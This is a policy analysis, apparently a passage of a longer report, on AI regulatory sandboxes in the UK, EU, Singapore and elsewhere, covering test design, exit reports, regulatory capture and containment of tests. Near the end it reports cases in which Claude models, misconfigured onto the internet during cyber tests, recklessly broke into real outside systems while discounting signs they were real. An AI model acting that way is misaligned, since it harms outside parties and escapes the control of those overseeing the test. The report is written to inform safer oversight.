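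A bank's system for detecting money laundering shows why this step is useful. Suppose the system flags 100 transactions, and investigators confirm that 40 are suspicious. The bank might report that 40% of its alerts are correct, but nobody has checked the 100,000 transactions the system didn't flag. If investigators check 1,000 of those at random and find two suspicious ones, the system has probably missed about 200 and caught only a sixth of the total. With just two cases in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be 50 or 500. A validation phase should expose this problem before the bank relies on the 40% figure.

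There are few published findings so far. On 19 October 2026 the FCA released examples of good and poor practice. According to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples focus on consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, highlights the risk of relying too heavily on AI suppliers. However, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on another sandbox, ordinary supervision and contact with industry as well as AI Live Testing, so it isn't a report on the live tests alone. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of the programme in the first quarter of 2027.

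The firms also show their weaknesses to the authority that can penalise them. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms. A bank that discovers its test misses most money laundering might reasonably prefer to fix the problem before telling anyone. The FCA could encourage openness by agreeing in advance how it will treat problems that firms report during a test.

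The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, runs a related sandbox for generative AI with Cyberport, a government-owned technology hub. It selected 15 projects from ten banks for its first cohort in December 2024 and 27 projects from 20 banks for its second in October 2025. Cyberport provides computing power, the banks try out their systems, and the regulator gives feedback. The computing power helps banks that lack their own hardware, but someone outside the bank still has to check the scores for the results to be independent.

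### Government institutes that test the most capable models

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most capable AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In August 2024, the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

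This is the only one of the four arrangements in which government staff normally run the tests themselves. They learn things that a regulator can't easily get from a company's report, such as how often a test breaks down or how much rewording the instructions changes a score.

The arrangement resembles a sandbox in that the institutes can get access to unreleased systems, keep sensitive details confidential, and develop test methods with others. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (November 2024) describes a joint test of a model with the US and UK institutes, meant to clarify best practice in international testing. When several teams test the same model, they can see how much their methods affect the results, which was hard to see in Singapore's one-to-one pairings. The UK institute has also published a toolkit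 for building technical sandboxes in which testers can let an AI agent run code or browse the web without endangering other systems.

However, these institutes test models under voluntary agreements, which set no legal standard to meet. If an institute finds that a model completes 60% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, it can report that result but can't declare that the model has failed. A competent authority under the EU's AI Act could at least ask whether a system meets the Act's requirements, even where their wording is vague.

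An institute also cannot suspend a test or stop a release under such an agreement. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The centre's findings were valuable, but OpenAI decided whether to fix the product. If a developer refused, the centre would have to persuade it or turn to a body with legal powers.

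Developers also influence what the institutes can find, since they can decide which version to share, how early to share it and whether to continue. But they may share more with a body that can't fine them. In AI Live Testing, by contrast, the FCA can act on what it sees at the banks taking part.

### Why companies join or stay away

Companies can choose from many more programmes than the four described here. The Datasphere Initiative now counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, compared with 31 in its January 2025 count. Most of the additions are older programmes, since 69 of the 90 launched before the end of 2024. The new count also includes sandboxes that test AI alongside other technologies, and some programmes that don't call themselves sandboxes.

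Sandboxes appeal to small companies largely because they help them understand how the law applies to them. The Norwegian company Finterai wanted banks to train a system for detecting money laundering together, but privacy rules prevented them from sharing transaction data. In the Norwegian data protection authority's sandbox, Finterai explored federated learning, in which each bank trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Small companies also want data, computing power and expert advice that they couldn't otherwise afford, and many hope that joining a sandbox will impress investors.

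Others have working prototypes that they can't get approved internally. FIN's *FCA publishes feedback on AI Live Testing* reports that many firms told the FCA's consultation on AI Live Testing that technically promising projects had stalled because of uncertainty about the rules and a lack of skills. A supervised test can give a bank's lawyers enough evidence to make a decision.

Large multinationals usually have lawyers who can interpret one country's rules, so they gain less from a national sandbox. They care more about anticipating how rules will differ between countries, influencing technical standards and strengthening their reputation. Some still bring specific legal questions. Meta, for example, used a Singapore sandbox for privacy technology to ask whether a browser or phone maker would count as collecting personal data under a proposed method of measuring advertising.

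Some companies join as suppliers. The chipmaker NVIDIA provides computing technology for the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, and NayaOne operates the platform the sandbox builds on. Suppliers can gain goodwill and future customers. Their help is useful, but an authority should be careful about letting a company that sells AI models also supply the tests that compare those models.

Cost and uncertainty are the main deterrents to companies joining a sandbox. A company needs a dedicated team for months, and it may have to reveal trade secrets without knowing who will own the results or who is liable if a test causes harm. Informal reassurance during the sandbox may also not lead to formal approval afterwards. The final recitals of the EU's implementing regulation rule out presuming that participants comply, so the Datasphere Initiative overstates the reward in the EU when it suggests that participation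 may create a "formal presumption of regulatory compliance".

Funding helps attract applicants, but it isn't always necessary. Singapore's privacy technology sandbox offered grants of up to half the eligible costs. Brazil's data protection authority offered neither funding nor computing infrastructure, but still attracted 17 applicants and chose three projects. A research centre at the University of São Paulo provides technical support for the authority's evaluations. University researchers are a good alternative to commercial testers, provided the participating companies don't fund their research, because they don't depend on those companies for future business.

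Confidentiality is harder to resolve. The Datasphere Initiative sensibly advises companies to get written assurances about their data and intellectual property, and to agree early on what will become public. But if every result stays secret, the people running the next sandbox can't learn which methods failed. An authority could agree to keep the product's results confidential but publish results about the method, for example that an LLM judge missed 12 of 60 planted errors. Other authorities could use that figure without knowing whose product it was.

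Companies also want one country's sandbox results to count in another. The FCA and the Monetary Authority of Singapore have moved toward this with a partnership that includes joint testing of AI in finance. Authorities need comparable methods to recognize each other's results. If one authority tests a medical chatbot by having it answer with a letter and another has it answer in prose, neither can safely accept the other's under-triage rate.

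### Which arrangement suits which purpose

The Airlock's arrangement works well when the main aim is to find out where the rules are unclear, because the company also wants to know and a rough error rate is often enough to expose the problem. The arrangement is a poor basis for deciding whether a product is safe, since the company has too much influence over the evidence. For that decision, the authority should choose and pay an outside tester and keep some test cases secret from the company.

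Pairing companies with specialists, as Singapore does, makes sense for new kinds of application when nobody yet knows what to test. The FCA's arrangement is better for learning how a method performs in live use, since the regulator and its partner can compare several firms and follow what happens to customers. Government institutes are the natural choice for sensitive tests, such as whether a model can help build a weapon, but another authority then needs the power to act on what they find.

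To find out whether an evaluation method works, an authority would have to combine parts of these arrangements. The EUSAiR pilot had only one outside tester. For the medical chatbot, the company could give two testers the same version, kept unchanged during testing, and the authority could pay both testers and choose the emergencies to test. Each tester would apply its own method to every case without seeing the other's scores. Emergency physicians would then review every case on which the testers disagreed. They would also review a random sample of the cases on which the testers agreed, because both methods might miss the same dangerous answer.

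## What sandboxes produce: guidance, standards and measured effects

If the emergency physicians found that one tester's LLM judge had missed a third of the medical chatbot's dangerous answers, every authority planning to use a similar judge would want to know. But turning a finding like this into common practice takes several documents, each with a different author.

### From a test result to common practice

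| Step | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit report | The authority records the judge's misses as well as the chatbot's score | The company refuses publication |
| Guidance | A regulator tells other companies to check such judges against physicians | The advice is too general to follow |
| Technical standard | A standards body sets a procedure, with sample sizes and limits | The body never sees the report, or wants evidence from more than one product |
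| Conformity assessment | The assessor asks for the check before the product goes on sale | The assessor accepts the judge's scores without it |

In the UK, a finding about LLM judges has got partway along this chain. The AI Airlock's pilot exposed faults in Philips's judge, and NHS England's project in the second phase confirmed that an LLM judge isn't enough on its own. MHRA's programme report lists that conclusion among its insights, but none of the report's 31 recommendations mentions LLM judges. The closest one calls for MHRA to publish detailed guidance on topics such as choosing performance metrics, so the finding will reach other companies only if the people writing that guidance include it.

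Some delay is sensible because a judge that fails on one chatbot might do well on another, or with better instructions. A standards body should want several sandboxes to get the same result before it writes a rule, and it needs access to their results to compare them.

In the EU, Article 58 requires sandboxes to make it easier for standards organisations to take part, but it doesn't oblige those organisations to use what they learn. Notified bodies may be able to apply the lessons sooner. According to the final recitals reproduced by Europalov, taking part should give these bodies early knowledge of the work in a sandbox and of how well it matches state-of-the-art benchmarks and test methods. A notified body that had watched the LLM judge fail could ask the next company for a check by physicians without waiting for a standard. The recitals add that involvement must not compromise the body's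 own tasks. Involvement could compromise them if the body helped design a test and later had to rely on that test to assess a product.

### What an exit report is worth

Article 57(7), as quoted by the compliance company Prighter, requires notified bodies and the market surveillance authorities that police products already on sale to take exit reports "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

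The assessor must consider the report but is free to disagree with it. If the report describes 300 triage cases in enough detail, a notified body could accept the results, perhaps after rerunning 30 of the cases, and spend its time on something else. If the report gives only an error rate, the body has little to reuse and may have to start again. So a company that wants a faster assessment has a good reason to let the authority record its methods in full.

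The word "positively" is hard to apply to a report that describes failures. A reasonable reading is that the assessor should give the company credit for sound work already done and follow up any problems, rather than count a missed heart attack in the product's favour.

The European Commission's draft rules also let market surveillance authorities ask for more information about a system that has been through a sandbox. A failure in the sandbox could therefore come up again years later. That would help investigators after an accident, but also give companies a reason to be careful about what they reveal.

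### Who gets to read it

A company can veto publication of its sandbox exit report. Under the text of Article 57(8) on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board also need the company's agreement to see an unpublished report. A company can therefore keep its failures from the Board, which writes the common templates for sandboxes and is best placed to warn other authorities.

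Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Competitors might learn from a report how a product works and where it is weak, or an injured patient's lawyer might use it against the company.

The public also has a strong claim to the results, because it pays for much of the supervision and patients may bear some of the risk. The final recitals say that sandboxes must ensure "a wide dissemination of the outcomes" to benefit other participants and the wider market. This appears in a discussion of the EU's limits on government subsidies, known as state aid. An authority that gave one company months of free advice and kept the results secret could appear to be subsidising it.

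Publishing results about the evaluation method but not the product removes much of this conflict, unless the company built the judge itself and hopes to sell it.

Letting companies decide whether to publish also skews the published evidence. Suppose 20 sandbox projects test the same LLM judge, and it works well in 12 and badly in eight. If companies publish ten of the successful projects but only two of the others, the judge will have worked well in 83% of published projects but only 60% of all projects.

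Annual reports could correct this. The Commission's draft required authorities to publish them and didn't make publication depend on participants' consent. An authority could use its report to say that the judge had worked in 12 of 20 projects, without identifying the projects.

The final recitals also encourage authorities to publish in at least one widely understood language. A technical warning published only in Finnish, for example, would reach few testers in Portugal.

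### Why results are hard to compare

Even published results may not be comparable. AutoMedica and OncoFlow, for example, both reported hallucination rates in the Airlock, but for different tasks and perhaps using different definitions of hallucination.

Authorities can also draw opposite conclusions from identical results. If a chatbot mishandles one of 60 test emergencies, its measured error rate is 1.7%, and the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 7.7%. An authority that accepts a measured rate of up to 2% would pass the chatbot, but one that requires an upper bound below 5% would fail it.

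A shared data format, like the Configurator's, can show that two error rates measure different things, but it can't convert one into the other.

One way to make the conversion is for both authorities to test the same reference chatbot as well. Here is an invented example:

| | Authority A | Authority B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's chatbot | 8% under-triage | 3% under-triage |
| Reference chatbot | 10% under-triage | 3% under-triage |

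A's company did slightly better than the reference chatbot, and B's company matched it. B's company appears to have the safer product in the top row because A's test is much harsher, as the reference chatbot's results show.

This comparison could still mislead if it used only one reference chatbot, because changing the answer format can affect some models and not others, as it did in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma case. Authorities would need several reference chatbots, and could not rely on the conversion if the two tests ranked them differently.

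Mutual recognition between countries makes comparability more urgent. Under Article 58(2)(g), in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, participation in a sandbox must be "mutually and uniformly recognised" and have the same legal effects throughout the EU. Although the final recitals refer instead to mutual recognition of the results, an exit report has the same limited effect everywhere. A German notified body must take a Spanish report into account just as it would a German one, but it doesn't have to accept that a 2% error rate measured in Spain is comparable to one measured in Germany.

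If notified bodies trusted every report equally, companies would have more reason to choose the most lenient sandbox, a danger Marcelin also warns about. Notified bodies can protect themselves by rerunning some of the tests, but this uses some of the time the exit report was meant to save.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies coordination as one of three main challenges for member states, along with building capacity and attracting providers. Running a single test together would avoid the need for conversion. According to The Brussels Times, the Council Recommendation that member states agreed in December encourages cross-border sandboxes, with agreements on how authorities share responsibility. The recommendation isn't specific to AI, but authorities planning a joint AI sandbox could borrow the idea and add a common test method to the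 agreement.

### Spain's guides and the Airlock's recommendations

Spain has moved fastest from testing to guidance. Marcelin credits its sandbox with enabling the guidelines that AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, published in December 2025. Guidelines like these avoid part of the confidentiality problem because an authority can describe a difficulty that several companies faced without publishing any company's exit report.

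AESIA's guidelines are official publications, but they don't have the legal force of a harmonised standard, so a notified body in another country could ask for different evidence. They also predate the Digital Omnibus's changes to the Act.

The UK's results are less advanced. Of the Airlock's 31 recommendations, 13 are for MHRA, ten are for manufacturers, seven are for the approved bodies that assess medical devices, and one is for everyone involved. MHRA presents all of them, including those addressed to itself, as matters "for consideration".

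Some of the recommendations are specific enough to act on. The MHRA should explain how companies can prove that human oversight is meaningful and how to check whether it weakens over time. Manufacturers should justify performance thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds, and record which groups of patients their test data underrepresent. However, none of the recommendations sets a number, such as how many cases a test needs or how often an LLM judge must agree with doctors.

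The recommendation closest to becoming law concerns predetermined change control plans. MHRA recommended statutory provisions for them and guidance on what they should contain. A draft regulation with such provisions appeared while MHRA was still preparing its report, so the report can't have prompted it, although the Airlock's earlier work may have influenced it. The guidance would still have to come after the regulation.

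The Airlock also supplied evidence to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which MHRA launched in September 2025 to advise it on a new regulatory framework. MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) says the programme "contributed directly" to the Commission's evidence, which shows that the Commission received the findings but not that it adopted any of them. The Commission's advice was also supposed to shape the Airlock's third phase, so each partly depended on the other's output.

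Utah's AI office can more clearly claim to have changed the law through its early work on mental health chatbots, but that work produced a rule for these products without improving how they are tested.

### What the Airlock's evaluation measured

The MHRA hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the Airlock's second phase. Woodnewton interviewed participants, observed some of the activities and ran a survey. It also collected the views of patients and Airlock staff.

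Participants were very satisfied, especially with the chance to talk openly with regulators. Their most consistent complaint was that the programme hadn't yet led to clearer guidance or changes in policy. One said the "real value" would come when the lessons reached guidance and regulation.

The engagement also lasted only six months, and the Airlock's technical experts thought that testing needed six to 12. Participants wanted more technical AI expertise within the programme and more involvement from patients and clinicians. Some found the workshops too theoretical, or dominated by people who knew the regulations best. Those regulatory specialists may settle what the rules mean without noticing that the proposed test is clinically poor.

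This feedback is useful evidence of how well MHRA ran the programme, but it provides little evidence about whether the tests worked. Companies can enjoy working with a regulator and still leave with a faulty LLM judge, and they may be happier if the judge gives their product high scores. MHRA's summary also gives no satisfaction scores or number of respondents, so readers can't tell how widely participants shared these views.

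The Department of Health and Social Care has since given the Airlock £1.2 million a year for 2026–2029. If the third phase takes seven products a year, as the second did, that comes to about £170,000 per product. That should cover some independent testing as well as advice, depending on staff costs. MHRA says it will use the new phase to turn its findings into guidance, as participants asked.

### Effects on firms in the UK's financial sandbox

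The best measurements of a sandbox's effects come from finance. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, published by the Bank for International Settlements in 2020 and revised in 2023, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied whether the FCA's sandbox helped fintech firms raise money. The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants in the first five rounds, between 2016 and 2019. After excluding large firms and those with incomplete data, the researchers were left with 56 firms.

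The researchers compared firms that had entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that would enter in a later round. The rounds were about six months apart, and both groups had passed the same selection. Comparing participants with ordinary firms would be unfair, because the FCA chose firms it considered innovative.

Firms raised about 15% more capital over the two years after they entered the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. Their chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from a base of 6.1%, an increase of about half. A second comparison, between 54 sandbox firms and 158 similar firms that never entered, found almost the same increase in capital. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the others.

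The 15% figure is hard to interpret because its size depends partly on the unit of money. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers used ln(1 + capital). With this formula, going from nothing to $1 million adds about 0.7 if capital is measured in millions of dollars, but about 13.8 if it is measured in dollars. The researchers report that their findings hold under other ways of handling the zeros, but the change in the chance of raising money is easier to understand.

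Selection is the bigger problem. Comparing early entrants with later ones accounts for the FCA's preference for good firms, but not for when firms choose to apply. A firm may apply just when its product is ready, which is also when investors become interested. It may also put off raising money until it can announce that the FCA has accepted it. Either would produce the jump in funding seen soon after entry. Cornelli and colleagues found that entry dates were mostly unrelated to characteristics such as a firm's age and location, but they acknowledge that entry wasn't random.

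*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same sandbox and reached a less favourable conclusion about its direct benefits. Participants did better than similar firms outside the sandbox, but they didn't do significantly better after it than before. This suggests that their advantage came more from the FCA selecting stronger firms than from the sandbox improving them.

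The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms in their funding data, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also followed firms for up to three years, while Cornelli and colleagues found the strongest effect in the first year. An early boost that fades would be harder to see in a three-year average.

Hellmann and colleagues found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry and other start-ups there raised more money. If the sandbox caused this, some of the firms that Cornelli and colleagues used for comparison may have benefited too, and the true effect would be larger than 15%. But the FCA may have chosen firms from industries that were already growing.

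The FCA could settle much of this by comparing the firms it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, which would largely remove the difference in quality. Outside researchers can't make this comparison because the FCA doesn't publish the names of rejected applicants.

### Harm and better methods

Neither financial study measured harm to customers. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to assess effects on consumers. A firm can also raise more money without its product becoming safer. Woodnewton's evaluation, as MHRA summarises it, didn't measure harm to patients or compare the quality of companies' test methods before and after the Airlock. So these studies provide no evidence that sandboxes reduce harm or improve evaluation methods.

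A sandbox's effect on harm would be difficult to measure. Suppose 10% of medical AI products normally cause a serious incident within two years, and a sandbox cuts this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 products that had been through the sandbox and as many that hadn't. At seven products a year, the Airlock would take about 60 years to reach 430.

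Improvements in evaluation methods are much easier to measure. When a company enters a sandbox, the authority could set aside 60 chatbot answers that physicians consider dangerous and keep them secret. At the end, it would run the company's original and improved LLM judges on those answers. If the original caught 36 and the improved one 51, the gain would be 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 40.

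The company might have improved its judge without any help. To check, the authority could follow Cornelli and colleagues' design and give the same test, over the same period, to companies it had accepted for the next round.

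## How supervision can weaken without any waiver

An authority that has spent six months helping a company improve its LLM judge may be reluctant to report that the judge still misses dangerous answers. Supervision is then weaker, even though every rule remains in force. It can also weaken when companies choose the most lenient authority, when customers mistake participation in the sandbox for approval, or when a test affects systems outside the test environment.

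### Advising a company, then enforcing against it

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's judgement shifts towards the interests of the firms it supervises. In a sandbox this can happen without lobbying. Officials meet the company's engineers over many months, learn about the product mostly from them, and may come to see its faults as the engineers do.

The officials also have a stake in their own advice. If they recommended an answer format that hid half of a medical chatbot's missed emergencies, a later investigation of the company would expose their mistake too.

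Some authorities are designed to both supervise businesses and run a sandbox for them. Ahern describes Spain's AI agency as a single, powerful supervisor with a built-in sandbox, meant to make compliance easier for businesses. The AI Office could hold both roles at EU level. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the regulation lets the office set up a sandbox, carry out on-site inspections and impose fines.

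The evidence of capture in sandboxes is suggestive at best. Ruschemeier summarises Regine Paul and Heidrun Åm's study of the Norwegian data protection authority, which deliberately keeps its sandbox advice separate from its formal orders. None of the authority's sandbox reports had clearly recommended prohibiting a project. The authority may be reluctant to do so, but it also favours projects with a public benefit, so it may see few that deserve a ban. If it had published 15 reports, and one project in ten deserved a ban, there would still be a 21% chance that none of the 15 did (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21). Ruschemeier considers the Norwegian model a success and credits the authority's strong position and openness.

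In a second, more critical study, Lucas Costa dos Anjos and Pablo Leurquin warn that Brazil's central bank could lose expertise, and so become easier to capture, if private companies take most of the initiative in its financial sandbox. Neither finding shows that a regulator let an unsafe product through.

The most direct safeguard is to have one team advise the company and another decide on enforcement, so that officials don't judge their own advice. The enforcement team should receive the full test records, because a summary by the advisers would reflect their view of the product. Even then, both teams answer to the same director, who may want the sandbox to look successful.

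Declarations of interest are cheaper but reveal less. They can show that an official owns shares in a participant or used to work there, but not that the official has grown sympathetic to the participant after months of meetings. The European Commission's draft rules on sandboxes didn't mention conflicts of interest, although the AI Act requires authorities to act impartially.

Civil society organisations could bring in people with no stake in the product. A patients' group, for example, might insist on testing the chatbot with messages about sick children after the company had asked to leave those messages out. The amended Article 58, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, doesn't name civil society groups among the bodies that sandboxes should involve. The Commission's draft mentioned them only in a recital, "where appropriate".

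A seat for such a group is most useful while the parties are agreeing on the sandbox plan, because deciding which patients to test for doesn't require access to trade secrets. Later, confidentiality may keep the group from seeing the results, and a volunteer may struggle to challenge a company's engineers on technical points.

The EDPS suggested another outside check when it asked the Commission to clarify the need for sandbox authorities and the authorities that protect fundamental rights to consult each other. Article 77 of the Act lets the fundamental rights authorities request documents about high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify when sandbox authorities should consult them.

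An authority can also test itself for capture. Officials from another country could review 20 finished projects without knowing the companies' names or the advisers' conclusions. Suppose the advisers had accepted 18 of the 20 test results, and the outside officials accepted only 12 of those 18 and neither of the other two. If disagreements were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all six going the same way would be 1 in 32. The advisers might still be right, since they know the products better. Adding a few files with known faults would help show which group was missing problems.

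### Choosing the most lenient sandbox

Member states run their own sandboxes and hope to attract AI companies with them. Ahern argues that companies will exploit the differences between countries, a practice known in the article as "sandbox arbitrage". An authority with a reputation for being "pro-tech" or captured by industry might draw the most applicants. If authorities also interpreted the Act differently, companies in different countries would in effect face different laws.

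The Commission's draft did little to prevent this. It let any interested provider apply without tying companies to their home country, and it didn't expressly require applicants to disclose that another authority had turned them down.

So far this is mostly a prediction based on other fields, such as finance and data protection. Only Spain's sandbox was open in mid-2025, so companies had no other to choose. Even many foreign applicants wouldn't prove that a sandbox was lenient, because companies also have good reasons to apply abroad, such as faster answers or officials who understand medical AI.

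The usual reply is that common rules and mutual recognition reduce a company's incentive to choose one country over another, because every authority would follow the same procedure and every exit report would have the same legal effect.

Mutual recognition gives reports from different authorities equal weight, even if one authority's test is easier to pass. Suppose one authority requires a company's chatbot to handle 300 test emergencies without a mistake and another requires only 60. A chatbot that mishandles 1% of emergencies would pass the first test about 5% of the time and the second about 55% of the time. The company would be about 11 times as likely to get a good report by choosing the second authority.

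Common rules would solve this if they covered the difficulty of the tests. The Commission's draft mainly covered procedure, so the two authorities in the example could both have followed it. Article 58 also has competing aims, since it calls for both uniform recognition and as much flexibility as possible for national authorities.

The limited legal effect of exit reports probably does more to discourage arbitrage, because a company gains little from a report that assessors are free to disagree with. Ahern cites a suggestion by Novelli and colleagues to strengthen the reports by giving participants a presumption of conformity when they leave, so that companies wouldn't have to repeat work they had done in the sandbox. That would save time, but it would also make the easiest sandbox much more valuable, so the EU should first make the tests comparable across sandboxes.

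Joint sandboxes are a stronger safeguard. Longo, Bagni and Seferi argue, according to Ruschemeier, that cross-border sandboxes could minimise this kind of shopping around. But they would remove the choice only between participating countries, and in mid-2025 Ahern found no sign that any countries were planning one.

Authorities could take a smaller step immediately by asking applicants where else they have applied and contacting those authorities. A company could still try several helpdesks informally before it applied anywhere, but it couldn't easily hide a formal refusal.

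### Participation read as approval

Brown and Piroska (2022), in *Governing fintech and fintech as governance*, use the word "riskwashing" in their critique of financial sandboxes. They use it to describe a regulator making a company's products seem less risky through activities that only superficially or narrowly resemble a real attempt to assess and reduce risk. The word recalls "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is.

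Ahern reports a similar worry that taking part in a sandbox could create "a false perception of safety and compliance in the market".

Admission to a sandbox is weak evidence that a product is safe, since a company may get a place because its product raises unusually difficult questions. Spain's sandbox chose 12 of 44 applicants and aimed for a varied group. Innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the selection score. Under the Commission's draft, authorities were to consider whether a project faced specific regulatory challenges.

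The study of the FCA's sandbox by Cornelli and colleagues suggests that investors respond to admission. But this is weak evidence of riskwashing, because investors may have expected fewer legal problems without believing the product was safe.

How serious the problem is depends on what companies can say in public. Here are four things the maker of the medical chatbot might put on its website:

| Claim | What it could conceal |
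|---|---|
| "Selected for the national AI sandbox" | Testing hasn't started |
| "Completed the national AI sandbox" | The chatbot may have done badly in the tests |
| "Tested in an AI sandbox" | The sandbox may have been a private service with no authority involved |
| "Approved by the national AI authority" | This is false, because sandboxes don't approve products |

The first three can be true and still mislead. The third is possible because, as Ahern notes, private companies sell access to their own AI sandboxes. Ahern also cites a study that found some confusion in the market about what "regulatory sandbox" means under the Act.

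EU consumer law already prohibits traders from falsely claiming that a public body has approved a product, which covers the fourth claim. The Commission's draft contained no rule on how participants could advertise their participation.

Authorities can add to the confusion. Ahern quotes a description of Luxembourg's planned sandbox as giving "an assurance of compliance" but not certification. The article calls this a pragmatic way to make the sandbox useful to companies. But a hospital buying the chatbot could easily take an "assurance of compliance" to mean that the authority had checked the product and found it lawful.

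An authority could address the company's side of this through participation terms that require any public mention of the sandbox to link to a short official page. The page would list what the participants had tested, what they hadn't and whether the tests were finished. This would work fairly well with hospitals and investors, who have time to read it. It would help less with a patient who sees only a logo, so the terms should also prohibit using the authority's logo in advertising.

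Advertising rules don't cover the regulator's own part in riskwashing. If the tests were too narrow, an official page could make them look more thorough than they were. The chatbot's page should therefore list what nobody tested, such as messages about children, and the authority should be as ready to publicise a failed test as a new group of participants.

### When a test is not contained

The clearest recent failures of containment happened in tests of advanced AI models' cyber abilities, which were run outside regulatory sandboxes. Supervisors can learn from these failures because a regulatory sandbox may include a technical sandbox like the ones used in those tests.

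Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the EU's enforcement of its AI rules.

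The UK AI Security Institute described a different kind of setup error in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, but the error had given them extra access at the start. That access was inside the test, so it threatened the accuracy of the result more than it threatened anyone outside the test. Readers can take the error into account because the institute reported it, but only new runs with the intended access would show how much difference it made.

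Both kinds of error could affect an ordinary product. Suppose testers connect the medical chatbot to a hospital's live booking system, thinking it is a copy. When the chatbot moves imaginary patients to earlier slots, real patients lose their appointments. Or suppose the testers accidentally give the chatbot access to the answer key. Nobody is harmed during the test, but the measured error rate can't be trusted.

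A supervisor should require an isolation check before every run, done by software that the test team can't switch off. The software would try to reach an outside address that the supervisor controls, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. The software would also compare the system's permissions with those in the sandbox plan.

A single inspection at the start isn't enough when the setup changes often. Suppose a company sets up the environment afresh for each of 500 runs, with a 1 in 200 chance of a misconfiguration each time. The chance of at least one uncontained run is about 92%. A check that catches nine out of ten misconfigurations would cut this to about 22%. That is still too high if the system could do serious damage, so the supervisor would want a second check that works differently, such as monitoring traffic leaving the network.

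The supervisor also needs a procedure for stopping a test immediately, because a formal decision to use the authority's legal power to suspend it may take days. The plan should name someone who can cut the connection without asking the team that wants to finish the test. Contact with any unexpected outside system should stop the run automatically. The parties should rehearse the procedure before testing begins, since an untried switch may not work.

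Finally, the supervisor should require prompt incident reports, with logs that neither the AI system nor the test team can alter. These reports should include near misses, because an open connection that a model didn't use is still a fault in the setup. The supervisor also needs outside reports, because a company's own assessment can be incomplete. Anthropic's covers four cases but not a separate one that UK government testers reported, so anyone relying on it alone would have undercounted the incidents.

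The Commission's draft required a plan to include a procedure for serious incidents only where the likely risks made one necessary and appropriate. Every plan should include one, because people who believe that a test is fully simulated will see little risk to the outside world and may leave the procedure out when a hidden connection makes it most important.

The draft was also unclear about which suspensions an authority had to report to the AI Office. The EDPS asked the Commission to specify that the duty covers both temporary and permanent suspensions. Reports of temporary suspensions would be especially useful, because a misconfiguration that interrupts one test for a day may also exist in other sandboxes.

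Even good checks sometimes fail, and the failure may harm people who had nothing to do with the test. Ahern suggests requiring participants to carry insurance that covers harm to third parties. This makes compensation more likely when the participant is a small start-up, though it doesn't prevent an incident. An insurer may also ask for its own evidence that the test environment is isolated.

### Too few people who can check

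Authorities have few of the skilled staff that all of these safeguards need. A sandbox needs people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and Ahern expects authorities to face a very steep learning curve. Even the EU's central unit for evaluating AI had only 36 people just before it gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

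Suppose a national authority has three technical specialists and 12 projects, each lasting six months. If the specialists do nothing else, each project gets about 32 working days of their time. If one of them moves to a separate enforcement team to reduce the risk of capture, each project's share falls to about 22 days.

An overstretched authority depends more on the company's own explanations, which makes regulatory capture more likely. It may accept 60 test cases because it has no time to check 300, and unintentionally run a lenient sandbox. Its reports may be too vague to correct a misleading advertisement. It may also have to take the company's word that the test environment is isolated.

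Previous experience probably helps. Ahern found that most of the countries with concrete plans in mid-2025 had already run a financial sandbox, compared with half of those without public plans. But countries with bigger budgets may find it easier to run both.

Authorities can share specialists or hire outside testers, but they still need someone who can tell whether a tester's work is good. The quickest remedy is to accept fewer projects and supervise them properly. This is in tension with Article 58, under which sandboxes should keep up with demand.

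Authorities could also drop tasks they do badly. Under the Commission's draft, they would consider whether a project was economically viable. The EDPS objected that this might be complex or even impossible for them to assess, and that the Act doesn't mention it. An official who has predicted that a product will succeed may also be slower to find fault with it.

### Why some companies and not others

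Taking fewer companies strengthens another objection, that sandboxes treat companies unequally. Ruschemeier points out that the principle of equal treatment forbids the state from favoring some actors over others, and that the law shouldn't contain arbitrary exceptions.

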